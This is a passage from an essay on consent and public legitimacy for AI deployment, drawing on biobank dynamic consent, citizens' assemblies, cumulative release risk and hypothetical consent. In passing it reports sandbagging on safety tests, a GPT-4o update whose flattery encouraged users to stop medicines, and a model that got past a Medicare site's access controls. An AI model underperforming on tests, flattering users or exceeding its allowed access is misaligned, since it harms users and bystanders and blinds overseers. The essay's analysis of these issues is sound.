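1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would put the questions to hundreds of millions of users, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months.
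2. People from different countries would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft.

The final text would have no legal force. Landemore expects it to gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, but admits that governments that signed that declaration violate it daily.

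The first stage is the weakest. Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with people in 88 countries and found some of the models more secular or more individualist than any society. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that AI summaries of public opinion can help people find common ground, but warns strongly against using them to make binding decisions. The first stage also depends on the companies whose products are in question, whereas the September proposal requires independence from them. Landemore wants the United Nations to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process, but by then the companies would already have asked the questions and written the draft.

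Online discussion has progressed further. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* reports that Taiwan has held citizen forums on AI governance on a Stanford platform that uses AI to help give hundreds of people a fair turn to speak. But Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

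### Can an assembly consent for everyone else?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving a citizens' assembly the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to it blindly. For example, a global assembly of 100 people might spend four days on a new AI model and approve its release by 70 votes to 30. A woman outside the assembly who thought the model was too dangerous would not have chosen its members, and she could not remove them or hold them to account.

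Someone might tell the woman that she should accept the decision because the members are people like her. Lafont replies that they were like her only when they arrived. They have since listened to experts and changed their minds, which was the purpose of the exercise, and their conclusions may now be far from what the public thinks. The woman also cannot assume that she would have changed her mind in the same way, since 30 members heard everything and still voted no.

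Revel and Pénigaud make a related point about deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random group before and after it discusses an issue. The result shows what people would think if they were better informed, so it is evidence only of hypothetical consent.

Deference is normal in a democracy, and defenders of minipublics can reply that citizens already defer to elected representatives, most of whom know less about AI than an assembly would after four days. But a voter can choose a representative who shares her values and vote against him if he disappoints her. She has no such control over the members of an assembly, which disbands when its work is finished.

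A better reply is that citizens can defer to a minipublic without doing so blindly. Mark Warren, a political theorist, and John Gastil suggested in 2015 that citizens could use minipublics as trusted advisers. In Oregon, panels of about 20 voters have studied upcoming ballot measures and written a page of findings for the official voters' guide. A voter can read the page, check it against other sources, and ignore it. Lafont does not object to this, since she wants minipublics to inform public debate instead of replacing it.

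A referendum can also follow the assembly. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters chose in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. In British Columbia, a 160-member assembly recommended a new voting system. It won 58% of the vote in a 2005 referendum, just short of the 60% required, so the province kept the old one. In both places the wider electorate made the decision, but no one can hold a worldwide referendum on each AI model.

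Giving everyone an equal chance of selection makes the procedure fairer, but it doesn't turn one person's agreement into another's. If Häggström's taxi driver chose one of his passengers by lot and she agreed to the jump after a thorough briefing, the others would still have a complaint.

Drawing lots can also leave small groups out. If 1% of people share an interest, the chance that an assembly of 100 chosen purely at random contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For an assembly of 40, like the Swiss one, the chance is about 67%. In a global assembly, that 1% would be some 80 million people. Australians make up only about a third of 1% of the world's population, so 100 people drawn at random would include no Australians about seven times out of ten.

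Organisers can reserve places for groups they know about, such as age groups or regions, but not for people whom a general-purpose model will affect in ways nobody has predicted. A bigger assembly is more likely to include these people, but they can still be outvoted, and because members have to talk in small groups, most groups will have none of them.

An assembly cannot consent on behalf of people outside it, but it can do much to test a developer's claim that the public would accept a product if people understood it. If a random group studies the product for four days, with speakers from both sides, and most members still want to stop the release, the developer can no longer blame their opposition on ignorance. A favourable verdict shows less, because the minority might include the people with the most to lose.

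Assemblies are also too slow to make some urgent decisions. The Swiss organisers published their report three months after their members met, and in 2026 OpenAI replaced some of its models in less time than that. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests using assemblies before and after urgent decisions. One assembly could meet in advance to set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and another could judge afterwards whether the institutions involved had acted legitimately. For example, a group of Australians could consider whether OpenAI should have taken four weeks to tell their government about the Medicare portal.

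## Dynamic consent and the power to withdraw

Citizens' assemblies end after a few days, but developers keep changing their models. Biobanks face a similar problem because researchers keep finding new uses for stored blood. Some therefore use dynamic consent, which means they stay in contact with each donor, usually through a website or an app, where she can see what the biobank is doing and change or withdraw her choices. If AI developers did the same, people would not have to make every decision based on what they knew at the start.

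### How a biobank keeps asking

Between 2011 and 2018, 13,393 adults in a rural valley in South Tyrol, northern Italy, joined a long-term health study called CHRIS. The researchers wanted to reuse samples for decades, but a 2003 Italian law required specific consent for each new study, and asking everyone again each time would have cost too much. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the compromise. The consent form is broad about the science, which covers heart disease, neurology, metabolism and cancer, but precise about who may see the data and who oversees the study.

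At the study centre, a participant watches a film about the study and answers twelve questions on a screen. To join, she must agree to some things, such as giving blood and having her samples stored. She can choose whether researchers may share her coded data with partner institutions, whether they may contact her again, and which findings about her own health she wants to hear. She also decides whether, if she dies or loses the capacity to decide, researchers should keep using her samples, anonymise them or destroy them.

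She can change these answers later on a password-protected web page or by telephone. To leave the study altogether, she contacts the centre, and she can ask it to destroy her samples. She can follow the study's work through newsletters, a website and public talks.

Participants have also influenced the questions. In 2018 the researchers began planning studies that would call people back because of their genes, so they asked participants which results they would want to receive. They then rewrote that part of the form to offer a choice about four types of result, each explained with an example of a genetic disease.

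Almost everyone said yes to almost everything. For example, 99.7% let the study share data with its partners. Opinions differed more about what should happen after death, with 86% wanting research to continue under the same terms, 9% wanting their samples and data anonymised, and 5% wanting them destroyed. People elsewhere seem to want this choice too. *Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data* (Kucharska, Ali and Moriarty, 2026) cites a survey in Jordan in which about 80% said consent forms should offer options for the use of samples after death.

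By 2018 only 22 CHRIS participants, about one in 600, had changed any of their choices. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes as the study grows, and they report that participants in a 2014 survey valued being able to change their minds. That is plausible, since people value a right to cancel even if they never use it. But half of the changes came within 18 days of signing, which suggests second thoughts about the form rather than reactions to news of the research. So far there is little sign that the option to change choices later affects what people decide.

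*Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* found similar stability in an Australian genetic screening project. About 80% of participants agreed to share data, and their choices hardly changed over roughly three years. Among those who had asked questions about the use of data, or whose partner had, only 32% agreed to sharing for medical research, compared with 82% overall. So the choices may matter a great deal, but mainly to a minority of participants.

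### Does more asking mean better consent?

The wider evidence is limited. *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* (Lay, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025) screened 1,611 papers and found only 12 that reported participants' or researchers' experiences. It identified 31 benefits in these papers, including greater trust and lower costs, and 8 challenges. But most of the papers were qualitative, so they cannot show how much dynamic consent improves recruitment, or whether people want to change their choices over time. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, a 2026 review, adds that existing schemes run only in particular settings and have had mixed effects on people's engagement.

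The two main challenges were the digital divide and consent fatigue. Some people lack the devices or skills to use an online platform, and others get tired of answering requests. CHRIS addresses the digital divide with paper materials, a telephone line and staff who help people at the centre. Lay and colleagues report that researchers can reduce fatigue by letting people give broad consent, but a donor who chooses this no longer decides about each study.

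Kristin Steinsbekk, Bjørn Myskja and Berge Solberg criticised dynamic consent in 2013. They argued that more information does not necessarily make consent more informed, because a donor who gets a message about every study may find it harder to notice the one that matters. They also expected most of the donor's choices to be trivial, between studies that differ only in minor details. Bruns and Winkler (2024) report both objections in *Dynamic consent* and add their own.

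Bruns and Winkler distinguish the technology from the rule about when to ask for consent. A biobank can use an app to keep donors informed under broad consent, or to ask them about every study. They don't object to using it to inform donors, but they reject the idea that respect for autonomy requires asking about every study. A donor who hears about a study she dislikes can withdraw, so she doesn't need a separate request for each one.

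They also imagine a donor, Melvin, who allows one study and refuses another because a woman leads it. They think a biobank has no duty to respect that choice, and that dynamic consent wrongly treats it like a thoughtful one. This objection is less convincing. Even under broad consent, Melvin could withdraw altogether because a woman runs the biobank, and people are entitled to refuse to give their blood for bad reasons. The example shows that a biobank doesn't have to let Melvin choose which studies to join, but not that letting him choose would be wrong.

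Their better argument is about what consent is for. Someone who thinks medicine neglects women's health wants research in general to change, but choosing where her own sample goes will hardly affect that. Similarly, a person who opposes AI agents that act without supervision can refuse to use one, but she is probably worried about other people's agents.

### Choosing how to be asked

Ploug and Holm, two ethicists working in Denmark and Britain, proposed letting each donor decide how often to be asked. They call this meta-consent. A Danish donor, Mette, might set up her profile like this:

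- **Publicly funded research on public health:** she gives one broad consent.
- **Research that could also have military uses:** researchers must ask her about each study.
- **Anything that uses her genome:** researchers must ask her about each study.

The first two entries come from an example by Mikkelsen and colleagues, who point out that meta-consent requires the donor to be competent both to set up a sensible profile and to answer the requests that follow. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* describes a test in which people in Denmark used a smartphone app to make these choices.

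Neil Manson thinks biobanks may offer meta-consent but have no duty to. In *The case against meta-consent* (2020), he argues that it is burdensome and that funders have no ethical reason to pay the extra costs. Ploug and Holm had objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that its account of the costs was incomplete and therefore misleading. Manson replied that their objection only strengthened his case.

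Ploug and Holm (2020) argued in *The ‘Expiry Problem’ of broad consent for biobank research* that broad consent goes out of date as research methods, purposes, types of data and governance change. They think meta-consent solves this problem.

This solves part of the problem. If Mette has asked to hear about each study that uses her genome, her answers will always be recent. But the broad consent in the first line of her profile will age like anyone else's unless somebody asks her to renew it. Manson's argument about the extra cost of asking also has less force when the person cannot refuse, because asking may then be the only way to give her any say.

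### Broad consent with regular news

*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* proposes a combination called dynamic broad consent. It draws on interviews with 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations. Nearly all wanted researchers to use health data, especially for rare diseases, but many disliked consenting to decades of use without knowing the purpose. One representative wanted to renew consent every five years, partly because AI might by then be able to identify people in data that is anonymous today.

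Under the proposal, a patient would give broad consent once. An app would then tell her regularly about finished and planned studies that use her data, and she could withdraw from all of them or only from some. If she did nothing, her original consent would continue.

The interviewees had suggested many different arrangements, so they did not choose this one. In a survey that Bruns and Winkler cite, most German cancer patients preferred broad consent to consent for each study. Dynamic broad consent could satisfy both groups, since people who want to decide about each study can do so and the others can ignore the app. It treats silence as agreement only when the person has already consented and knows how to refuse.

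European law is moving towards a weaker version, in which people must object if they don't want to take part. The European Health Data Space gives people a new right to opt out of the reuse of their health data, according to *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* (Grech and Pace, 2026). Lawmakers have not yet settled how this right will fit with the consent donors have given to biobanks. For example, a donor might agree to one study at a hospital and opt out nationally without realising that the two choices conflict.

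### Notices, thresholds and opt-outs for AI

An AI company that adopted dynamic broad consent would have to tell people about new abilities as well as new features. Besides announcing that its assistant now has a calendar, it might have to announce that the model can now find security flaws in ordinary websites, which matters even to people who will never use the calendar.

CHRIS can announce a study before it begins because studies are planned in advance. AI companies often learn what a model can do only after releasing it. Häggström notes that, at least since GPT-4 in 2023, people have kept discovering new capabilities in leading models for many months after release. Some notices would therefore come late, and a company could promise only to send them soon after it learned of a new capability.

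Asking users to approve every change would also wear them out. Someone who used ten AI products that each changed monthly would get 120 requests a year. It would be better to ask again only when a model crosses a threshold that matters.

Companies already use thresholds for their own decisions. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which tested models in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It rated the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and the highest rating became the model's overall rating. OpenAI's rules limited what it could do with a model based on that rating. A rise from medium to high could also trigger a notice to everyone and a new request for users' consent. For risks to the public, it could trigger a decision by whichever body has authority to approve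 the release.

Thresholds work only if the tests detect the change. Häggström warns that a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hid its hacking skill would stay below the threshold, and nobody would get a notice. The thresholds therefore need a backstop that does not depend on testing, such as asking for approval again every year.

Meta-consent fits personal assistants well. Ana, who began by asking ChatGPT about recipes and her lease, could let an agent arrange her calendar without asking, require it to ask before each payment, and forbid it from writing to her landlord. She can make these choices herself because they concern her own accounts.

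Opt-outs protect bystanders much less. A website's owner can ask AI agents to stay away, but the request works only if they comply. The access controls on the Medicare site were about as clear a refusal as an owner can give, and they did not stop OpenAI's model. Scott Shambaugh said no to an agent, and that did not protect him. An opt-out for bystanders would have to bind the companies that build agents and the people who run them, with penalties for ignoring it.

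### Reporting harm

Bystanders can at least report what has happened to them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes collecting people's reports of problems with a particular AI system and combining them to look for patterns, some of which would lead to action. Its main example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users so much that it encouraged some to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI had not spotted the problem beforehand. After users posted examples online, the company reversed the update within about a week.

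The users were partly lucky, because flattery is funny and easy to share. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing how extended conversations with ChatGPT had fed relatives' spiritual delusions. Those reports led to no comparable response, although the problem was probably also harder to fix.

Combining reports can reveal patterns that individual cases don't show. Doctors noticed several cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of reports to VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, showed that the added risk was mostly in younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator forwards complaints to the companies concerned, which must reply. That helps individual customers but makes a pattern across thousands of them easier to miss.

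For general-purpose AI, an outside body seems a better choice than the developer to collect the reports, provided the law requires developers to tell it when they update their models. A developer knows when it changed a model and can fix it quickly, but it can also ignore embarrassing reports. An outside body would know less about the model, but it could publish what it found and put pressure on the company.

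The proposal lets people report a system that affects them even if they don't use it, so Shambaugh could have filed a report. Medicare patients couldn't have, because they didn't know about the intrusion. Reports also come only after harm has happened, usually several times. Reporting therefore suits harms like bad medical advice or slander, but it wouldn't help against a catastrophe that happens only once.

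### What withdrawal can undo

A CHRIS participant who withdraws can have her samples destroyed, but studies that have already used them remain published. Similarly, Ana can close her account but can't take back what her agent has already sent.

A developer whose model runs only on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. This may harm users who depend on the model, such as a clinic that has built its booking system around it, so the developer should plan for that before they sign up. Switching a model off prevents further use but does not undo what people have already done with it.

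Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the model, since a single copy is enough to keep it in use. Publishing weights therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety than offering the same model online. Where possible, the developer should offer the model online first, when it can still recall it if someone finds a mistake.

Bystanders have nothing to withdraw from, so they can only ask somebody else to stop.

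OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI gradually. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful models gives people and governments time to experience the benefits and drawbacks and to pass laws. He added that it lets people work out together what they want while the stakes are fairly low.

The public learned far more about chatbots from using them than it would have from reading about them, which is a good argument against developing a very powerful model in secret and releasing it all at once. But gradual release doesn't give the public a way to refuse the next model. Similarly, a biobank that kept its donors well informed but never let them withdraw would not have their continuing consent.

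OpenAI can stop its own work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, it described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

That is fast, but somebody first has to know that there is a reason to give the order. OpenAI may not have noticed the Medicare intrusion for about two months. The company also decided when to pause and when to start again, and nobody outside it had a right to demand either. A regulator with the power to order a halt would give the public a better substitute for withdrawal, at least for models that run on the developer's computers.

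Some risks leave no time to use an off switch. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, although they called further work "highly desirable" in their report. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and also called for more research. If that judgment had been wrong, OpenAI might not have been able to switch GPT-4 off, as it could have after most other mistakes.

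### Thirty-five small risks

Dynamic consent presents decisions one at a time, and a series of acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Scott Aaronson said he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction for the sake of advanced AI. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that to each release. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and so may the makers of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Häggström says that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

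Suppose each release has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* releases without one is 0.98ⁿ. After 10 releases it is about 82%. It first drops below 50% at the 35th release, so by then a catastrophe is more likely than not to have happened.

One reply is that releases are not independent. Perhaps there is a 2% chance that every model of the present kind is lethal and a 98% chance that none of them is. The first release would then show which is true, and the other 34 would add no risk, so the total would be 2% rather than 51%.

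This is a fair point about the example, but the calculation doesn't need independence. It gives the same result whenever each release carries a 2% risk given that all the earlier ones went well. So the reply works only if a safe release lowers the risk of the next one. A company that estimates the risk of each new model at 2% and releases it anyway will reach even odds of catastrophe at the 35th release, however closely related its models are.

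Defenders of gradual release can argue that the risk falls with each release because developers learn from it. If the first release carried a 2% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never reach 4%, however many releases there were. But newer models are also more capable, which could make the risk rise instead. If it started at 0.1% and doubled each time, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would fall below one half at the tenth release.

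Developers have learned from past releases, including how to detect flattery, but it is less clear that they have learned much about the worst dangers. Häggström thinks no model has caused a disaster for society mainly because none has yet been capable enough to seriously challenge the safety tests. If so, a safe record with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones. Even if all the models were equally dangerous, 34 safe releases would be compatible with a risk as high as about 8% each, at the usual 95% confidence level. And if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody would survive to see a record that includes it.

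Gradual release also means more releases. Ten small steps are safer than one large one only if each step carries, on average, less than about a tenth of the large one's risk. That may well be true, since small steps are easier to understand and reverse, but developers should have to show it.

A limit on risk therefore has to cover the whole series. If the public accepted a total risk of 2%, split equally among 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. The limit would have to cover every developer, because ten companies that each created a 2% risk would together create a risk of about 18%. It would also have to cover dangerous tests, since the model that got into the Medicare site had not been released.

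People would be tempted to reset the limit after each success. Once 34 releases have gone well, those risks are in the past, and the 35th again seems to carry only a 2% risk. Aaronson's 2% was the total risk he would accept for everything advanced AI might bring, so someone who accepts another 2% for each new model takes on far more risk than Aaronson agreed to.

Nobody can measure a risk of 1 in 1,700 for a new AI model, so a regulator could not just add up the figures. But a constant risk per release, however small, will eventually add up to more than any limit if the releases continue. The regulator could therefore require developers to show that each release was less likely to end in catastrophe than the one before, and that the risk was falling fast enough to keep the total within the limit. If they could not, the releases would have to stop. Each notice to the public should also give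 the best estimate of the total risk so far and of the risk still to come, because a person could agree to 35 releases one by one that she would have refused as a series.

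## Justifying risk without actual consent

A woman driving to work exposes every cyclist she passes to a small chance of death. She doesn't ask their permission, and hardly anyone thinks she should. So people accept that one person may sometimes impose a risk on another without consent. If a regulator kept the total risk from AI below some limit, bystanders would still bear the remaining risk without having agreed to it, so the regulator would need to justify that risk on grounds other than actual consent.

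### What people would have agreed to

Doctors usually need a patient's consent to give her a blood transfusion. If she arrives unconscious and will die without one, they may go ahead, because she would surely have agreed if she had been awake. Enoch (2017) uses this case in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* to ask when such hypothetical consent can justify anything.

Political philosophers have used the same idea on a larger scale. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, or what they would believe. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject.

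Neither test gives a clear answer about AI. Suppose people behind Rawls's veil must decide whether to allow a model that will probably make everyone richer but might kill them all. Rawls thought that people who don't know the probabilities, and who face a possible outcome they would find intolerable, should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so they would probably refuse. His critic John Harsanyi thought they should choose the option with the highest average well-being, so they might accept. Rawls was also writing about a society's basic institutions, not about single products.

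The result of Scanlon's test depends on whether people complain before or after the harm occurs. Imagine a model that saves a billion people five minutes each but will cause ten of them to die. Beforehand, each person faces a 1 in 100 million chance of death, roughly the risk of driving a mile in the United States, and few people would object. Afterwards, ten families can complain that someone died so that others could save five minutes. Philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about which complaint matters. If only the later complaint mattered, driving to the shops would be wrong too, since some of those trips kill people. But the earlier complaint is easy to answer only when people know the odds, and nobody knows the odds for the worst dangers of AI.

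Wong argues that geoengineering raises a further difficulty. Changing the climate could change what a good human life is like, so people would have to agree on much more than wanting health and income. An AI that could do nearly all paid work would raise the same problem. A nurse who loves her job and a clerk who hates his could both be reasonable and still disagree about whether anyone should build it.

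Even if everyone would have agreed to a risk, they have not actually agreed to it. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to on Monday. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does not help a thirsty person.

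Enoch also considers the objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. The unconscious patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live, but that wish seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Similarly, if people would accept an AI model because its benefits far outweigh its risks, the developer should simply show that the benefits are that much greater.

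Enoch answers with two more unconscious patients, neither of whom would agree to a transfusion if awake. One fears needles and would gladly be rid of the fear. The other is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to who she is and forbids the treatment. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the first, but that treating the second is at least much more troubling. The doctors need not share her faith or think it a good reason to refuse, and a Jehovah's Witness's different beliefs would count in the same way. Hypothetical consent is therefore a way of respecting what the patient herself would deeply want, whatever her reasons.

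Enoch thinks people want two things from autonomy. They want to live by their own deepest commitments (nonalienation) and to have the final say over certain matters (sovereignty). Hypothetical consent works only for the first. When his daughter withholds the salt at dinner for the sake of his health, she doesn't threaten anything he deeply cares about. But if he insists on having it, the decision is his, even though he would have decided otherwise under better conditions. Enoch thinks politics is largely about sovereignty. A dictator whose policies matched everyone's deepest commitments would still deny them the final say, and Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent cannot justify political authority.

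That seems right, and it limits what AI companies can claim. A developer can use people's commitments to decide what not to build, such as a model that imitates the dead without their families' permission. But claiming that people would agree if they understood doesn't settle who may risk everyone's lives. Doctors guess what an unconscious patient wants because she can't tell them, whereas most bystanders to AI can answer for themselves, and some have already said no.

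### What the exposed person gains

A better justification for the risk the driver imposes on the cyclist is that the cyclist also benefits from motor traffic. He may drive too, and even if he doesn't, vans bring his food and an ambulance would come if he fell. Sven Ove Hansson, who rejected informed consent for large groups, proposed a test along these lines in 2003. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

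The words "that person's" make this much stricter than adding up costs and benefits. Suppose a new AI model raises everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, because it helps criminals and occasionally fails in hospitals. It also leads to medicines that cut the risk by 4 in 100,000, but only for the half of the world's people who can get them. Among eight billion people, the model would cause about 80,000 deaths a year and prevent about 160,000. Most cost-benefit analysts would approve it.

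Grace, an imaginary maize farmer in Malawi, has no internet connection and cannot get the new medicines. Her risk has gone up by 1 in 100,000 and she has received nothing. The 80,000 lives saved overall are a great good, but they are other people's lives, and under Hansson's test their gain cannot offset her loss.

A developer could reply that AI will help Grace indirectly, through better seeds or a malaria vaccine. If it does, the exchange may be fair. But she bears the risk now, while the vaccine is only promised and may never reach her. The developer or a government could improve on this by ensuring that she gets the medicines. Her yearly risk would then fall by 3 in 100,000 overall, and she would have much less to complain about.

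It is less clear which benefits should count, but it would be sensible to include only those that a person would lose if the risk went away. The cyclist's benefits would then include the ambulance, and Grace's would include whatever AI actually brings her. Hers would not include the measles vaccine she had as a child, which no AI company gave her. A defender might instead count everything she has gained from technology, which probably includes the benefits of vaccines and mobile phones. But that reasoning would allow anyone to impose a new risk on a person who had benefited enough from old ones.

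A good exchange can still wrong someone who had no choice about it. If a stranger takes a woman's car and leaves twice its value in cash, he has made her richer but still wronged her, because the car was hers to keep. Lack of choice matters less for small risks that nobody can avoid imposing, which is why the driver need not stop and negotiate, but it matters a great deal for large ones. No one can compensate Grace if the model kills her along with everybody else, so an exchange that included a real chance of that would have to be very good.

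### Sixteen conditions for an experiment on society

Nobody could work out Grace's gains and losses in advance, because few of a new technology's effects are known when it appears. Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology easily, but they do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel would introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. He prefers this to trying to predict better, as many ethicists do, because some surprises will come anyway.

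He therefore treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Google Glass, a computer worn as a pair of glasses, counted as one, but a new bridge of a familiar design would not. A Philosophical Disquisitions post about his work (2016) compares the iPhone, whose social effects were just as uncertain, with a revolutionary cancer drug. Society would have demanded a decade of trials before allowing the drug to be sold.

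Van de Poel thinks informed consent is too narrow a test for such experiments. He went through three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) and matched their rules to four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted the rules to technology, where researchers often cannot say who the subjects are. This gave him sixteen conditions:

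| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits.<br>2. Someone monitors the effects while protecting privacy.<br>3. Those in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to.<br>4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible.<br>5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more.<br>6. They stay flexible and avoid locking society in.<br>7. They do not undermine society's resilience. |
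| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits.<br>9. Responsibilities are clear. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The subjects are informed.<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment.<br>12. The subjects can influence how it runs.<br>13. The subjects can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, or get extra protection or particular benefits.<br>15. The hazards and benefits fall fairly.<br>16. Harm is reversible, or those harmed get compensation. |

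The tenth and eleventh conditions largely fill the role that informed consent has in medicine. People must still be informed, but a public body approves the experiment. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority could approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, so he relies on the last five conditions to protect that minority.

OpenAI's dots, agents that work through a user's apps between conversations, are a useful test case because they are recent and affect people who never signed up for them.

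**The containment condition is partly met.** Users can limit what a dot can access, and OpenAI can switch off the model. But a dot that can use email can affect anyone its user writes to, and the Medicare intrusion showed that OpenAI does not always contain its models, even before release.

**OpenAI has partly met the condition of gradual scaling.** It has released dots in stages since September, but van de Poel wants developers to learn something from each stage before starting the next. A few months of use can reveal that an agent books the wrong flights, but not whether people stop checking its work after a year. OpenAI also changed the model partway through, so some of what it learned from the first users may no longer apply.

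**Van de Poel's condition of democratic approval is not met.** No elected body, or regulator answerable to one, had to approve dots. The EU's AI Act comes closer to meeting this condition, but it does not require approval of each release.

**The condition that people be able to withdraw is met for most individual users but not for bystanders.** A Plus subscriber can delete her dot, but a landlord who gets messages from a tenant's dot has nothing to withdraw from.

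**The requirement that harms be reversible is mostly unmet.** Nobody can unsend an email that an AI agent has sent. OpenAI's terms cap the compensation it owes users, and a bystander who was harmed would have to sue to get any.

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that other moral reasons can outweigh, so failing to meet one does not by itself make dots unacceptable. This is sensible for an agent that mostly arranges calendars. But he does not rank the conditions, so a company could point to ten it meets while ignoring the one that matters. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, good monitoring and clear responsibilities cannot make up for weak containment, because there may be no chance to try again with better safeguards.

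### Why companies test on the public

Van de Poel's first condition requires developers to try all other ways of learning about a technology, such as laboratory tests, before letting people use it. But laboratory tests are a poor guide to how a language model behaves in use, and Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, argues that developers can learn some things only by letting people use the model. Banning such use would therefore keep everyone from learning them.

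However, such research is hard to do fairly. If researchers do not know whom a system has affected, they cannot compensate anyone or give vulnerable people extra protection. Companies may choose to test where oversight is weakest. They can also keep their findings private, so the people who bore the risk may not even learn the results.

Mollen also doubts that spotting a problem early helps much, because developers cannot redesign a language model the way they would a toaster. This is too pessimistic, since OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering within about a week of releasing it. Mollen's point holds better for organisations that test someone else's model. A school that finds a fault in a chatbot, for example, usually cannot fix it and can only stop using it.

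The EU's AI Act has some of the protections Mollen wants. Tests of high-risk systems in real conditions, outside the supervised schemes called regulatory sandboxes, require informed consent, extra protection for vulnerable people and a registered plan. Once such a system is on sale, its provider must monitor it and act on serious malfunctions, but doesn't need consent from everyone the system affects, even though more people are exposed than during testing.

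### The Reddit experiment

In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, told its members they had been in an experiment. For several months, researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments there to test how persuasive the comments were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the accounts used posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

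The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. They admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important.

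Research ethics sometimes allows studies without consent. In the United States, a review board can waive consent if, among other things, the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise. The Zurich team had an argument of this kind, but it fails mainly because of the deception. Someone who describes a painful experience to a stranger, wrongly believing the stranger has been through it too, has reason to feel used, even if the comment she reads is kind. The researchers also had an alternative, since OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without posting anything to the forum.

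Still, the Zurich researchers had to answer to an ethics commission for what they did to one forum, while a company can release a more persuasive chatbot to hundreds of millions of people without such a commission's approval. The company is more honest in one respect, since its users know they are talking to a machine. But neither the users nor the people they go on to persuade know how persuasive it is.

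Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, looks for something that could justify the difference between academic and company research and rejects four candidates:

- **Risk.** Company tests can be dangerous too. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian.
- **Setting.** Both kinds of researcher work in public places and online.
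- **Purpose.** Universities sometimes develop products, and companies sometimes try to solve social problems.
- **Professional role.** Scientists have accepted special duties, but if only those who accept duties had them, the most willing would carry the heaviest burden.

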